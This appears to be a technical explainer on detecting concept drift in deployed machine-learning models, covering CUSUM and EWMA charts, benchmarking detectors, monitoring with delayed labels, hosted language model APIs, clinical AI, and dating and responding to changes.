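Most of the results use one classifier, and changing the classifier can change how the detectors rank. Iovine and colleagues scored detectors by *mean time ratio*, which is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of changes detected. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, DDM scored 29.6 with a naive Bayes classifier, ahead of CUSUM at 14.2. With a Hoeffding tree, DDM scored 1.1 and CUSUM 40.4. The score is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms.

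Iovine and colleagues use a deliberately simple classifier to reduce its influence on the comparison. It divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common label among those of the last W observations that fall in the same cell, so an old rule stops affecting its predictions after exactly W observations. They score each detector by multiplying the share of changes it detects, the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 minus its delay as a fraction of the longest delay allowed. ADWIN detected the most changes but gave many false alarms, and no detector was best on every measure. EWMA missed so many changes that they left it out of some comparisons.

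### Why accuracy is a poor test of a detector

Many papers evaluate drift detectors without known change points by retraining the classifier after every alarm and measuring its accuracy. Albert Bifet's *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) showed that a detector that detects nothing can score well on this test. In that study, rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than using any of the drift detectors.

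Bifet attributes this to dependence between neighbouring labels, which may also explain ECDD's high accuracy on the electricity data. If each label matches the one before it 85% of the time, a model that has seen only the last few observations will mostly repeat the latest label and be right about 85% of the time, even if its inputs are useless. Every false alarm discards older data and moves the model closer to repeating the latest label.

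Frequent alarms can improve a classifier's accuracy even when neighbouring labels are independent. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, simulated a detector that raises alarms at random and rebuilt the classifier after each one. Across 500 artificial streams, accuracy was higher when the detector missed fewer changes, but it also tended to be higher with more false alarms. On two of the seven stream generators compared, accuracy was almost unrelated to detection quality because the injected changes hardly affected the classifier.

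*The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that better accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a detector found drift. This is right, but a user who cares only about accuracy may still prefer the most accurate method. In that case, the detector should be more accurate than a schedule that retrains equally often without looking at the data.

### Testing a detector on past data

The benchmark's basic method also works for a single model, with two changes. The data should stay in their original order, and the detectors should all have the same false alarm rate before their delays are compared. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% and a log of a million labelled predictions. Its users want to detect a rise to 15% and accept one false alarm every 10,000 predictions.

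1. **Split the log.** Use the first half to set thresholds and the second half for the test. If the model learns during use, let it learn in the test too.

2. **Match the false alarm rates.** Run each detector on the unchanged first half and adjust its threshold until it gives about 50 alarms. Chance typically moves this count by about seven, or 14%. That matters little, because by Lorden's formula a 14% difference in ARL0 changes the delay by only about 11 predictions. Exclude any detector that cannot reach the target.

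3. **Inject changes at random moments in the second half.** To raise the error rate from 10% to 15%, turn each correct prediction into a wrong one with probability 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%. If the model learns during use, alter its inputs or labels instead and rerun it, because its learning may erase the rise. Try several sizes of change.

4. **Set a deadline.** The deadline should depend on how much harm a late alarm does. In CapyMOA's tutorial, one detector raises an alarm 599 observations after the second of two changes. Its recall is 0.5 with a deadline of 500 observations and 1.0 with a deadline of 600.

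5. **Compare the delays, including the misses.** Count each miss as a delay equal to the deadline. Suppose one detector finds every change after 400 predictions, while another finds half of them after 200 and misses the rest. The second looks twice as fast if the average leaves out its misses. With a deadline of 2,500, its average delay is 1,350.

6. **Add a random detector.** Alarms at random moments, once every 10,000 predictions on average, would fall within 2,500 predictions of a change 22% of the time. A useful detector has to do much better.

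Comparing detectors without matching their false alarm rates can badly distort the results. Page-Hinkley with its default settings takes nearly four times as long to detect the rise to 15% as the CUSUM with an ARL0 of 10,000, but more than half of that gap comes from its much lower false alarm rate. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, ADWIN needed a setting 45 times stricter to match a CUSUM's false alarm rate.

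The test data should also be the kind the detector was built for. CapyMOA's tutorial runs its detectors on a stream that jumps from 0s and 1s to whole numbers between 6 and 11. HDDM-A raises 123 alarms for this one change, which the tutorial attributes to the detector's sensitivity. But HDDM-A's limits assume values between 0 and 1, so the example doesn't measure how often HDDM-A raises false alarms on an error stream.

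## Monitoring models when labels are late or missing

A chart of a model's errors cannot react until the true labels arrive, so late labels add to the chart's own delay. The CUSUM designed for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% takes about 310 predictions to detect it and gives a false alarm about once every 10,000 predictions. If the classifier makes 1,000 predictions a day and each label comes a week late, the alarm comes about 7,310 predictions after the rise. By then the model has made about 365 extra mistakes, compared with about 15 if the labels had arrived immediately.

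Late labels also make a higher threshold more sensible. Raising ARL0 from 10,000 to a million adds about 380 predictions to the delay. That would more than double the delay with immediate labels, but here it adds only 5%, and false alarms fall from one every ten days to one every three years. A team can also pay for quick labels on a random sample. At 100 labels a day, the CUSUM gets the 310 it needs in just over three days.

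Labels that arrive at different speeds can distort the measured error rate. Suppose customers report a mistake after three days, while the team counts a prediction as correct if nobody has complained after 30. If the number of predictions grows by 1% a day, the mistakes in today's labels come from a busier day than the correct predictions do. The error rate among arriving labels is then 12.7% when the true rate is 10%. The CUSUM rises when the error rate is above 12.4%, so it eventually gives a false alarm. Charting each day's predictions together, once all their labels are in, avoids this.

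### What to chart instead

When labels take too long, users can chart the model's inputs or outputs as a substitute, since these are available immediately. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that this assumes drift in the substitute suggests a loss of accuracy. Each substitute detects some drifts and misses others.

| Signal | Drift it can catch | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | New populations, faulty sensors, changed units | New correct answers for the same inputs |
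| Mix of predictions | Classes becoming more or less common, growing bias towards one class | Mistakes in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Confidence scores | Inputs that the model finds ambiguous | Inputs on which the model is confidently wrong |
| Embeddings (a network's internal numerical summary of each input) | New kinds of image or text that simple features do not reveal | Differences that the network has learned to ignore |
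| Reconstruction errors | Inputs unlike the training data | Changes that make inputs easier to reconstruct |
| Estimates of the model's error | Loss of accuracy itself, if the estimate's assumptions hold | Harm that the estimated error does not measure |

The first five signals depend only on the inputs and the model. If the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the distribution of these signals doesn't change either, so no threshold can detect the problem. This happens to a loan model if its applicants look the same as last year's but default more often because interest rates have risen.

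Some drift shows up sooner in these signals than in the error rate. The spam filter's error rate stayed at 10% while the share of all messages it wrongly admitted rose from 5% to 9% and the share it wrongly blocked fell from 5% to 1%. If 40% of messages are spam, the total share it blocks falls from 40% to 32%. In units of σ, this shift of 0.16 is about as large as a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, and the chart can detect it without labels.

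Confidence scores can provide an estimate of the error rate. If a model is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence, and the same holds at every other confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But drift can make confidence and accuracy diverge. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists calibration among the properties that a change in a deployed system can alter, so the estimate may be wrong after the kind of change that monitoring is meant to detect.

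### A CUSUM on estimated error

Radio receivers can estimate a model's error without labels because part of the signal is known in advance. A phone sends *pilots*, symbols the receiver already knows, and the receiver uses them to estimate how the radio path distorted the signal. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, simulated a neural network trained on many kinds of radio path to do this. Their monitor hides 6 of 24 groups of pilots, has the network reconstruct them from the rest, and averages the squared difference between the reconstruction and the noisy measurement. The noise on a hidden pilot is independent of the reconstruction, so on average it adds its own variance to the squared difference. Subtracting that variance gives an unbiased estimate of the network's squared error on the hidden pilots.

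The pilots used for scoring must be hidden from the methods being compared. When Darabi and colleagues scored the network and a conventional method on pilots that both had already used, the conventional method looked better in 129 of 130 conditions, although the network was better in 40 of them. With hidden pilots, they identified the better method in 124 conditions.

They then compared three monitors, each set to raise an alarm in 5% of time windows under reference conditions. The table gives the share of windows with an alarm when conditions changed.

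| Monitor | Network's error at least 1.5 times the reference | Network's error at most 1.2 times the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| Network's internal activations | 58% | 34% |
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |

The input monitor hardly distinguished harmful drift from harmless drift. Combining five windows improved the error-estimate monitor, which then gave alarms in 96% of harmful windows and 8% of harmless ones. The same change raised the other two monitors' alarm rates in harmless windows to 60% and 53%.

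To detect lasting drift, Darabi and colleagues run an upward CUSUM on the estimate from each window, with k set to half the smallest rise worth detecting. The threshold is log(ARL0)/ω, where ω (Cooper and Meyn's v) depends on the baseline distribution. They estimated ω from 100 baseline windows, using a formula that assumes well-behaved tails. The chart met its false alarm target in 113 of 135 test cases. In the worst case, its ARL0 was only a fifth of the intended value.

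Most failures occurred at high signal strength, where a few windows had very large errors. Estimating ω from the observed windows instead, with a safety margin from the bootstrap, met the target in 128 cases, and in all 135 with 200 baseline windows. At high signal strength, this nearly doubled the threshold. The targets were only 50 to 200 windows and each test stream had 500, so the result for each case is based on few independent false alarms. The tests also simulated a new user for every window, but a real user stays connected for many windows, which would make successive estimates correlated.

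An accurate estimate of a model's error can still mislead if that error is the wrong quantity to measure. When Darabi and colleagues used the estimated error to choose between the network and the conventional method, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed to decode, compared with 16% to 17% for the conventional method alone. The network's total error was smaller, but more of it was in the direction that most affects the receiver.

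### Many features at once

A model with 20 input features can have one chart per feature, with the allowed false alarm rate divided among them. As with many sensors, this adds little delay when a single feature shifts. For a total ARL0 of 10,000, two-sided CUSUMs with k = 0.5 take about 22 observations to detect a 1σ shift in one feature, compared with 16 if that feature were the only one monitored. But if all 20 features are independent and each shifts by 0.25σ, evidence builds slowly in every chart, and the first alarm takes about 200 observations.

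A *multivariate EWMA* pools the evidence. It applies the usual recursion to the whole vector of features xₜ:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, with z₀ equal to the baseline mean vector μ₀.

It then reduces the result to one number, the distance from the baseline,

Tₜ² = (zₜ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zₜ − μ₀),

and raises an alarm when Tₜ² exceeds a threshold. Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Some versions use the covariance of zₜ instead, which is λ/(2 − λ) times as large in the long run, so the threshold changes by the same constant factor. By a rough calculation, a chart with λ = 0.05 and an ARL0 of 10,000 takes about 30 observations to detect the 1σ shift in one feature and about 25 to detect the small shift in all of them.

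The matrix Σ also lets the chart detect when features stop moving together. Suppose two sensors on one machine have a correlation of 0.8, and both EWMAs are 1σ from the baseline. T² is 2/(1 + 0.8) = 1.1 if both are high and 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 if one is high and the other low, whereas separate charts for each sensor treat the two cases alike.

Ronald Crosier's 1988 *multivariate CUSUM* adds each new vector of deviations to a running total, then shortens the total by k without changing its direction. For independent features, a total of (3, 4) has length 5, and k = 0.5 shrinks it to (2.7, 3.6). If the length before shortening is k or less, the total resets to zero. The chart raises an alarm when the length after shortening exceeds h.

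These charts need an accurate estimate of Σ. With 20 features, Σ has 210 distinct entries, and errors in estimating them cause false alarms or missed shifts.

**One detector per feature in practice.** Faithfull, Rodríguez and Kuncheva (2018), in *Combining Univariate Approaches for Ensemble Change Detection in Multivariate Data*, tested both approaches on 96 datasets. Each stream began with 500 examples from some of a dataset's classes, then switched to the remaining classes, either at once or over 100 or 300 examples. They ran every detector 100 times on each dataset.

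The single-feature approach ran a copy of one detector on each feature and raised an alarm when at least a set percentage of the copies detected a change. Testing 12 types of detector with seven percentages, from 1% to 50%, gave 84 combinations. The alternatives were three multivariate detectors, including one based on Hotelling's T² test, that compare two neighbouring windows of data.

None of the three reached the top 20 in either of two rankings. The best combinations used SEED or ADWIN and required few copies to agree. ADWIN with 1% agreement gave almost no false alarms and missed 6% of changes. Among the charts, MOA's CUSUM with 1% agreement came fourth for speed, with an average delay of 160 observations. DDM, HDDM and ECDD did worse than chance because they are designed for a stream of errors, not raw features. Changes in datasets with more features were more likely to go undetected,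 whatever the approach.

The result is weaker evidence against multivariate detection than it looks. Faithfull and colleagues did not match the false alarm rates. Hotelling's test ran for an average of 499.95 of the 500 observations before the change without an alarm, so it was stricter than necessary, which partly explains its delay of 433. Swapping classes also tends to shift individual features, which favors running a separate detector on each feature. In a case study on network attacks, a vote among the three multivariate detectors ranked ninth on false alarms and missed changes. None of the three was an EWMA or CUSUM that accumulates evidence across features.

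*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses a multivariate EWMA to monitor a digital twin, a model that predicts a physical system's behaviour from its sensor data. The chart tracks the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how much and in which direction each new observation would change the model's parameters. While the system behaves as before, these gradients vary around a fixed average. When the system changes, they shift in a consistent direction, sometimes before the average error has risen much. Computing the gradients requires the true outcome, which here arrives only one step after the prediction.

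The last layer of the model has 3,600 parameters, far too many for a full covariance matrix, so Chen and colleagues keep only the variances. T² is then a sum of squared single-feature EWMAs, each divided by its variance, and ignores correlations between features. In their separate test on a small regression problem, this version detected drift sooner and with fewer false alarms than the full matrix.

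In a simulated system, the chart used λ = 0.05, with 200 observations to estimate the baseline mean and variances and another 500 to set the threshold. It detected a change at step 200 after 7 steps and one at step 1,500 after 13. Updating the model changes its gradients, so the chart needed a new baseline after each update, and monitoring stopped for about 850 steps after the first alarm. In 30 simulations with the best method of updating, the chart missed no changes and gave false alarms in three.

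### Hosted language models

Many applications call a language model that another company runs and can change without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, lower numerical precision and new system prompts among the possible changes. The application's own prompts, documents and tools can also change. Labels for free-form answers are scarce, but a user can send the same prompt repeatedly and chart the responses. Because the input stays constant, any shift beyond random variation must come from the service.

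For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and asked for one token, or word fragment, in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the token itself. These log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because other users' requests share the same hardware. Chauvin and colleagues averaged each token's log probability over the latest 24 checks and over the 24 before that, then calculated the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They reported a change when this statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

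The 12-standard-deviation rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any, although one said that it makes changes regularly. Monitoring totaled 42.8 years across all the models, or about 375,000 hourly checks, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to produce 37 alarms. Nobody knows the rule's true false alarm rate on these data. The published examples show lasting jumps, which random noise would rarely produce. But a change in the log probabilities may not affect users' answers, and in one case the cause was probably a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text.

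The method costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that analyse longer answers. In a test on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, it also separated altered from original models best. Its main limit is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services that responded on one large marketplace returned. Because it compares two neighbouring days, it also shares a weakness with rolling baselines, in that a slow drift over several weeks barely changes the statistic. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would accumulate that drift, and Chauvin and colleagues name CUSUM as an option to explore.

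When log probabilities are unavailable, *You've Changed* (2025) uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, to compare samples of text generated on two dates. Running the test daily requires a stricter threshold than the usual 5%.

A CUSUM can also monitor a model's reasoning within a single answer. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a provisional answer after each reasoning step and measure that answer's *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Entropy typically stays high for a while and then drops sharply. Xu and colleagues estimated its distribution before and after the drop from 100 example problems, then summed the log-likelihood ratios and stopped the reasoning when the sum reached a threshold. The alarm marks a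 change that the user wants, and a false alarm stops the reasoning too early.

Averaged over three models and three sets of hard questions, accuracy was 63.1% with the CUSUM, compared with 64.3% for uninterrupted reasoning and 59.8% and 58.7% for two rival stopping rules. The CUSUM saved about 10% of tokens based on the results table, although the paper's summary gives 11.1%. The entropy data also show that confidence is an imperfect substitute for labels. In one model, accuracy rose from below 20% before the entropy drop to just over 60% after it, so just under 40% of the confident answers were still wrong.

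### Clinical AI

Hospitals often wait months for a diagnosis that confirms or refutes a model's prediction. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue for separate tests of whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen, and for methods that need few labels.

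*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) charts a cancer detector's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, in 200 simulated batches of 1,000 cases. The CUSUM quickly detected a lasting drop after batch 100. Detection would be slower in real screening, because only the cancers count towards sensitivity. If one woman in 100 has cancer, a batch of 1,000 contains about ten cancers, and at a true sensitivity of 85% the sensitivity measured in each batch has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A CUSUM with an ARL0 of 1,000 batches then takes about 13 batches, or 13,000 women, to detect a fall to 75%. Cancers that both the model and the doctors miss are found only later, which adds to the delay.

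FDA researchers have built a tool for this kind of calculation, AIM-CU. Given an acceptable false alarm rate, it returns CUSUM settings and the expected delay in detecting a given drop in performance. The agency also runs research projects on data drift and on monitoring across several hospitals, according to FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*. These tools have no regulatory approval, and FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* states that the agency has not evaluated whether the listed tools suit any specific use.

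The FDA also has not settled what it expects of manufacturers. In 2025 it asked for public comment on ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real World Evaluation of AI Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request set no requirements. Industry groups replied that existing controls are sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. That position is hard to reconcile with the 9% figure, unless those controls already catch drift without a written plan.

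Hospitals can also replace slow labels with *surrogate* ones. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a system in which a language model reads radiologists' reports, extracts a diagnosis from each, and compares it with the imaging model's prediction. Mistakes in the surrogate labels add to the charted error rate. If 5% of the surrogate labels are wrong, independently of the imaging model's mistakes, an imaging model with a true error rate of 10% appears to be wrong 14% of the time. If the share of wrong surrogate labels rises to 10%, perhaps because radiologists adopt a new report template, the apparent error rate rises to 18%, although the imaging model hasn't changed. Checking a small random sample of reports by hand each week, and charting the surrogate's mistakes separately, would show whether the surrogate labels or the imaging model had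 changed.

### When people act on the predictions

A model's predictions can change the outcomes that its users later chart. Suppose a hospital model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. When doctors treat 30% of the group, 34% deteriorate. Once they trust the model more and treat 80%, the figure falls to 24%. A chart of outcomes against predictions raises an alarm, although the model's estimate of untreated risk is as accurate as before.

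The same effect can hide a real failure. If the untreated risk rises to 50% while treatment rises from 30% to 80% of the group, the share who deteriorate falls from 34% to 30%. The model now underestimates the untreated risk, but on the chart it appears to overestimate it. Retraining on these outcomes would push its estimates further below the true untreated risk.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) develops a CUSUM for this problem that can use the outcomes of untreated patients alone. It controls false alarms even if the model and the doctors' use of it change over time. Leaving out treated patients is valid if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the doctors' decision to treat is unrelated to risk. The second is that any tendency to treat the sicker of these patients stays constant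 over time. Growing trust in a model could break both assumptions, because doctors may begin to treat patients they would previously have left untreated.

The method also runs short of data on high-risk patients, where data matters most. When doctors treat 80% of these patients instead of 30%, the untreated share falls from 70% to 20%, and the chart takes 3.5 times as long to collect the same number of outcomes. If doctors treat all of them, the chart has no information about the group. The method also assumes that outcomes are visible immediately, so any wait for them delays detection further.

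A randomly chosen group for whom nobody acts on the model's predictions would provide the missing outcomes. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants that its model rejects and chart how many default, though it will lose money on some of these loans. Hospitals have less freedom, because withholding an effective treatment from high-risk patients may be unethical or illegal. They can still randomise when doctors are unsure whether to treat, but the results apply only to such patients.

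## Acting on an alarm

After an alarm, the responder first needs to know when the change began. That date determines which products to inspect, which log entries to read and which observations to use for training a new model.

### Dating the change

A CUSUM estimates that the change began at the first observation after the sum was last zero. The chart has to store only one extra number, the time of that zero. In Bourazas's example of twenty samples, the estimate was sample 8 when the shift actually began at sample 11, because the readings just before the shift happened to be high.

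The CUSUM's last zero before the alarm gives the best-fitting start time for a shift of exactly the design size. If the true shift is larger, k is too low, so mildly high readings just before the change count as part of it and the estimate tends to be too early. If the true shift is smaller, the sum can return to zero after the change, so the estimate tends to be too late.

The *likelihood estimate* does not fix the size of the shift in advance. It scores each possible starting time by S²/(2w), as in the generalized likelihood ratio test, where S is the sum of the w deviations since then, and picks the highest score. At the alarm in Bourazas's example, the scores are:

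| Start | Samples (w) | Sum (S) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 8.42 | 5.06 |
| 8 | 6 | 8.29 | 5.73 |
| 9 | 5 | 7.88 | 6.21 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.03 | 6.18 |
| 11 | 3 | 5.98 | 5.96 |
| 12 | 2 | 3.89 | 3.78 |
| 13 | 1 | 2.90 | 4.21 |

The estimated change point is sample 9, but a change at sample 10 or 11 fits the data almost as well. Running the chart to sample 20 does not move the estimate, because only samples near the change help locate it.

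Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, compared the two estimates on simulated batches of 50 items. The defect rate was 10% through batch 100, then rose. The CUSUM was designed for a rise to 13% and had an ARL0 of 370 batches. The table shows the average estimate of the last good batch, with the root mean square error in brackets.

| New defect rate | Last zero | Likelihood |
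|---|---|---|
| 11% | 148.0 (76) | 153.1 (78) |
| 13% | 101.0 (7.8) | 107.1 (15.1) |
| 15% | 97.9 (5.6) | 102.6 (7.3) |
| 20% | 97.0 (5.4) | 100.6 (2.4) |

The CUSUM's last zero is the better estimate of when the change happened if the shift is near the design shift, and the likelihood estimate is better for much larger shifts. Neither works at 11%, where the sum still tends to fall after the change. For a shift in a normal mean, Pignatiello and Samuel (2001) recommend the likelihood estimate after a CUSUM or EWMA alarm. The likelihood estimate requires stored observations, except with FOCuS, which already keeps the starting time of its best-fitting curve.

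Either estimate can be far off. In data on defective beads from a jewellery maker, the CUSUM was last at zero at batch 43, and the likelihood estimate was batch 50. Emura and Ho's weighted average of the two was batch 49, with a 95% interval from batch 41 to batch 53, when the alarm occurred. That interval may be too narrow, because in their simulations at the design shift, such intervals contained the true date only 63% to 72% of the time.

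Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, build confidence sets for the time of the change with guaranteed coverage. They test every observation up to the alarm as a possible changepoint and keep those that the data do not rule out. In simulations of a 1σ shift with neither mean known exactly, the 90% sets contained 15 to 24 observations on average, which was about the length of the detection delay.

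The guarantee applies only to alarms that come after a change. If a false alarm comes before the change, no set of past observations can contain the date of the change. In one test with a change at observation 500 and frequent false alarms, the sets contained the true date in 90% of the runs where the alarm followed the change, but in only 55% of all runs.

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a later method that uses ranks and needs no model of the data. It assumes that the order of observations within each period is irrelevant, which excludes correlated readings. The method can estimate the earliest and latest plausible points of the change. Observations before the earliest point are safe to treat as baseline, and those after the latest are safe for retraining. In one example, a stream of 399 white wines switched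 to red at wine 400. At 90% confidence, the earliest plausible point was wine 387, so the winery could release the first 386 wines and would hold back 13 good ones.

### Finding the cause

An alarm can come from chance, an outlier, a fault in the data pipeline or a real shift. The pattern of evidence usually differs:

| Cause | Size and persistence | Streams that moved | Fresh labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
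| False alarm | Disappears in new data | Usually one | Same error rate as before |
| Outlier | One or two extreme readings | Usually one | Same error rate as before |
| Pipeline fault | Often sudden, lasts until repaired | All that share a sensor, table or software release | True outcomes as before, though the model may make more mistakes |
| Real shift | Lasts, and may grow | Related streams from separate sources | Outcomes, or their relation to the inputs, have changed |

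New data are the best check for a false alarm. The readings that set off the alarm are high partly because the chart stops when they are high. In Bourazas's example, the likelihood estimate of the shift at the alarm is 1.58, but the true shift is 0.45. The seven samples after the alarm average 1.12, three standard errors above the baseline, which is strong evidence of a real shift. For the sound sensor, the mean of the 20 readings after an alarm has a standard error of 0.45 decibels, so a 2-decibel shift from the worn bearing would be clear within 20 minutes.

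Confirming an alarm on an error stream takes more data. Suppose a chart gives a false alarm every 10,000 predictions on average, and the error rate really rises from 10% to 15% about once every 50,000. Five in six alarms are then false. After each alarm, the team labels 400 new predictions. The probability of finding 50 or more mistakes is about 93% if the rise is real and 6% if it is not. Finding that many therefore raises the probability of a real change from one in six to about three in four.

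A wider spread can set off a chart for the mean, so it helps to check whether the mean moved. *Diagnostics after a Signal from Control Charts in a Normal Process* recommends likelihood estimates of both the mean and the standard deviation after an alarm. No method tested in the paper worked well for every pattern of change, but these estimates did best overall.

A pipeline fault is easy to mistake for a real shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls if people listen less, but also if a faulty join between users and their activity records fills in zeros. The model's inputs can look identical in both cases, but more subscribers leave only in the first.

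Mistaking one cause for the other also makes estimates of the drop in model performance inaccurate. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score without current labels, using one method that assumes the population changed and another that assumes the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What happened | Assume no change | Assume changed population | Assume changed recording |
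|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

In both cases, the wrong assumption gave a worse estimate than assuming that nothing had changed.

Labels showing which subscribers left take weeks to arrive, so the team usually has to find the fault without them. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes such an investigation. The team confirms that the latest retraining ran successfully, then looks for outside causes. The age distribution of users has not changed, and activity has fallen equally in every group, which makes a competitor's campaign aimed at young adults unlikely. The team traces the activity feature back to its source table and reruns the model on a snapshot from before a recent software release. Activity and predictions return to normal, so the release caused the fault.

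### Choosing a response

A false alarm calls for restarting the chart. An alarm caused by a pipeline fault calls for repairing the pipeline rather than retraining the model, because a model retrained on faulty data would learn to expect the fault and fail once it was fixed. Leest and colleagues also warn that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its urgency. A failed join that empties a whole group of columns may hardly affect the model, while a short delay in updating one feature can do serious harm.

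If the shift is real, the smallest update that fixes the problem is usually best. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer studies, describes a series of updates that starts with *recalibration*, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but keeps the model's ranking of cases. If a model predicts an average risk of 10% and the actual rate is now 15%, adding about 0.46 to the log-odds of every prediction roughly corrects the average. A predicted risk of 30% then becomes about 40%. Recalibrating this way requires estimating only one number, so a few hundred outcomes can be enough. If the ranking has got worse, the model needs new weights, and if its inputs are no longer informative enough, it needs new inputs or a replacement.

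Evidence from clinical models supports trying recalibration before refitting. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every way of updating beat leaving the model alone, and that recalibration did best with frequent updates on recent data. Refitting often needed much more data to match it. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, also found recalibration more reliable when current outcomes were few and the error was about the same across the range of risk. They recommend setting aside a current sample to test whichever update the team chooses.

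Retraining is also worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes rules that weigh the cost of retraining against the "staleness cost" of keeping the old model. Suppose retraining costs as much as 2,000 mistakes and the model makes 1,000 predictions a day. If the error rate has risen from 10% to 15% and retraining brings it back to 10%, retraining recovers its cost in 40 days. If the rate has risen only to 11%, this takes 200 days.

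### Which data to keep

Retraining a model as soon as the alarm is raised can mean training it mostly on data from before the change. The CUSUM for a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 310 predictions after the change to raise its alarm, so about 690 of the latest 1,000 predictions come from before the change. Discarding everything before the estimated date of the change removes most of them, but leaves little data to train on.

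Data from before a change improve the estimate of the new mean if the change is small, but worsen it if the change is large. An estimate from 20 new readings alone has a typical error of 0.22σ. Adding 20 old readings reduces the error to 0.17σ if the mean has shifted by 0.1σ, but raises it to 0.52σ if the mean has shifted by 1σ. The error is the same with or without the old readings when the shift is about 0.3σ. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* suggests mixing old and new data when new data are scarce, but notes that the proportions are a matter of judgement.

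The detector starts storing observations when the EWMA crosses a *warning level*, which is below the alarm limit. In one version of ECDD, Ross and colleagues set the warning level at half of L. If the EWMA falls back below it, the detector discards the stored observations. If the EWMA reaches the alarm limit, the classifier retrains on them instead of starting from nothing. At an error rate of 10%, the formula for an ARL0 of 400 puts the alarm limit at 0.44 and the warning level at 0.27. One mistake raises an EWMA of 0.1 to 0.28, which starts the storage, and a correct prediction then lowers it to 0.22, which ends it. False warnings are therefore common, but they use only a little memory.

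In Ross and colleagues' tests, the warning level raised accuracy by at most 0.01 and in one case lowered it by 0.01. The changes in those streams were so large that the detector had few observations to store before the alarm. Small shifts take longer to detect, so a warning level can help more, and Ross and colleagues suggest setting it lower for such shifts.

### Alarms or a schedule

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared alarms with a fixed retraining schedule in 3,933 runs. The simulated streams had 10,000 observations, a change halfway through and a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. When the model also learned from every label, no retraining policy made a practical difference. When it did not, a fixed schedule beat ADWIN and a simple error threshold by 9 to 16 percentage points after abrupt or gradual changes. The alarms beat the schedule only when the data switched back and forth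 between two states.

A badly set threshold partly explains this result. The simple detector retrained when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, and the normal rate was about 24%. The 200-prediction rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points, so it exceeds the threshold by chance about one time in seven. The detector used most of its budget before the change. The result is therefore weak evidence against a chart with a calibrated ARL0, which Dasari did not test.

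Retraining on a schedule has another advantage over retraining once at the alarm, because each retraining after the change uses data with less of the old pattern than the last. A team that relies on alarms can copy this by planning a second retraining for when enough new data have arrived.

### Matching false alarms to the rate of change

The right ARL0 depends on how often real changes happen. In Ross and colleagues' simulations, ECDD was more accurate with an ARL0 of 100 than with 600 when the change happened at observation 50, but not when it happened at observation 200.

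A rough formula follows from Lorden's delay, log(ARL0)/KL. Suppose changes come every M observations on average, a false alarm costs c, and each observation of delay costs d. The cost per change is then c × M/ARL0 for false alarms plus d × log(ARL0)/KL for delay, and it is smallest at

ARL0 = M × c × KL/d.

The best ARL0 is therefore proportional to the time between changes, M. For a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, KL is 0.0122 and each prediction of delay adds 0.05 mistakes. If a needless retraining is as bad as 50 mistakes, the best ARL0 is about 12 times M. If it is only as bad as five, the best ARL0 is about the same as M, or about one false alarm for every real change.

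### Restarting the chart

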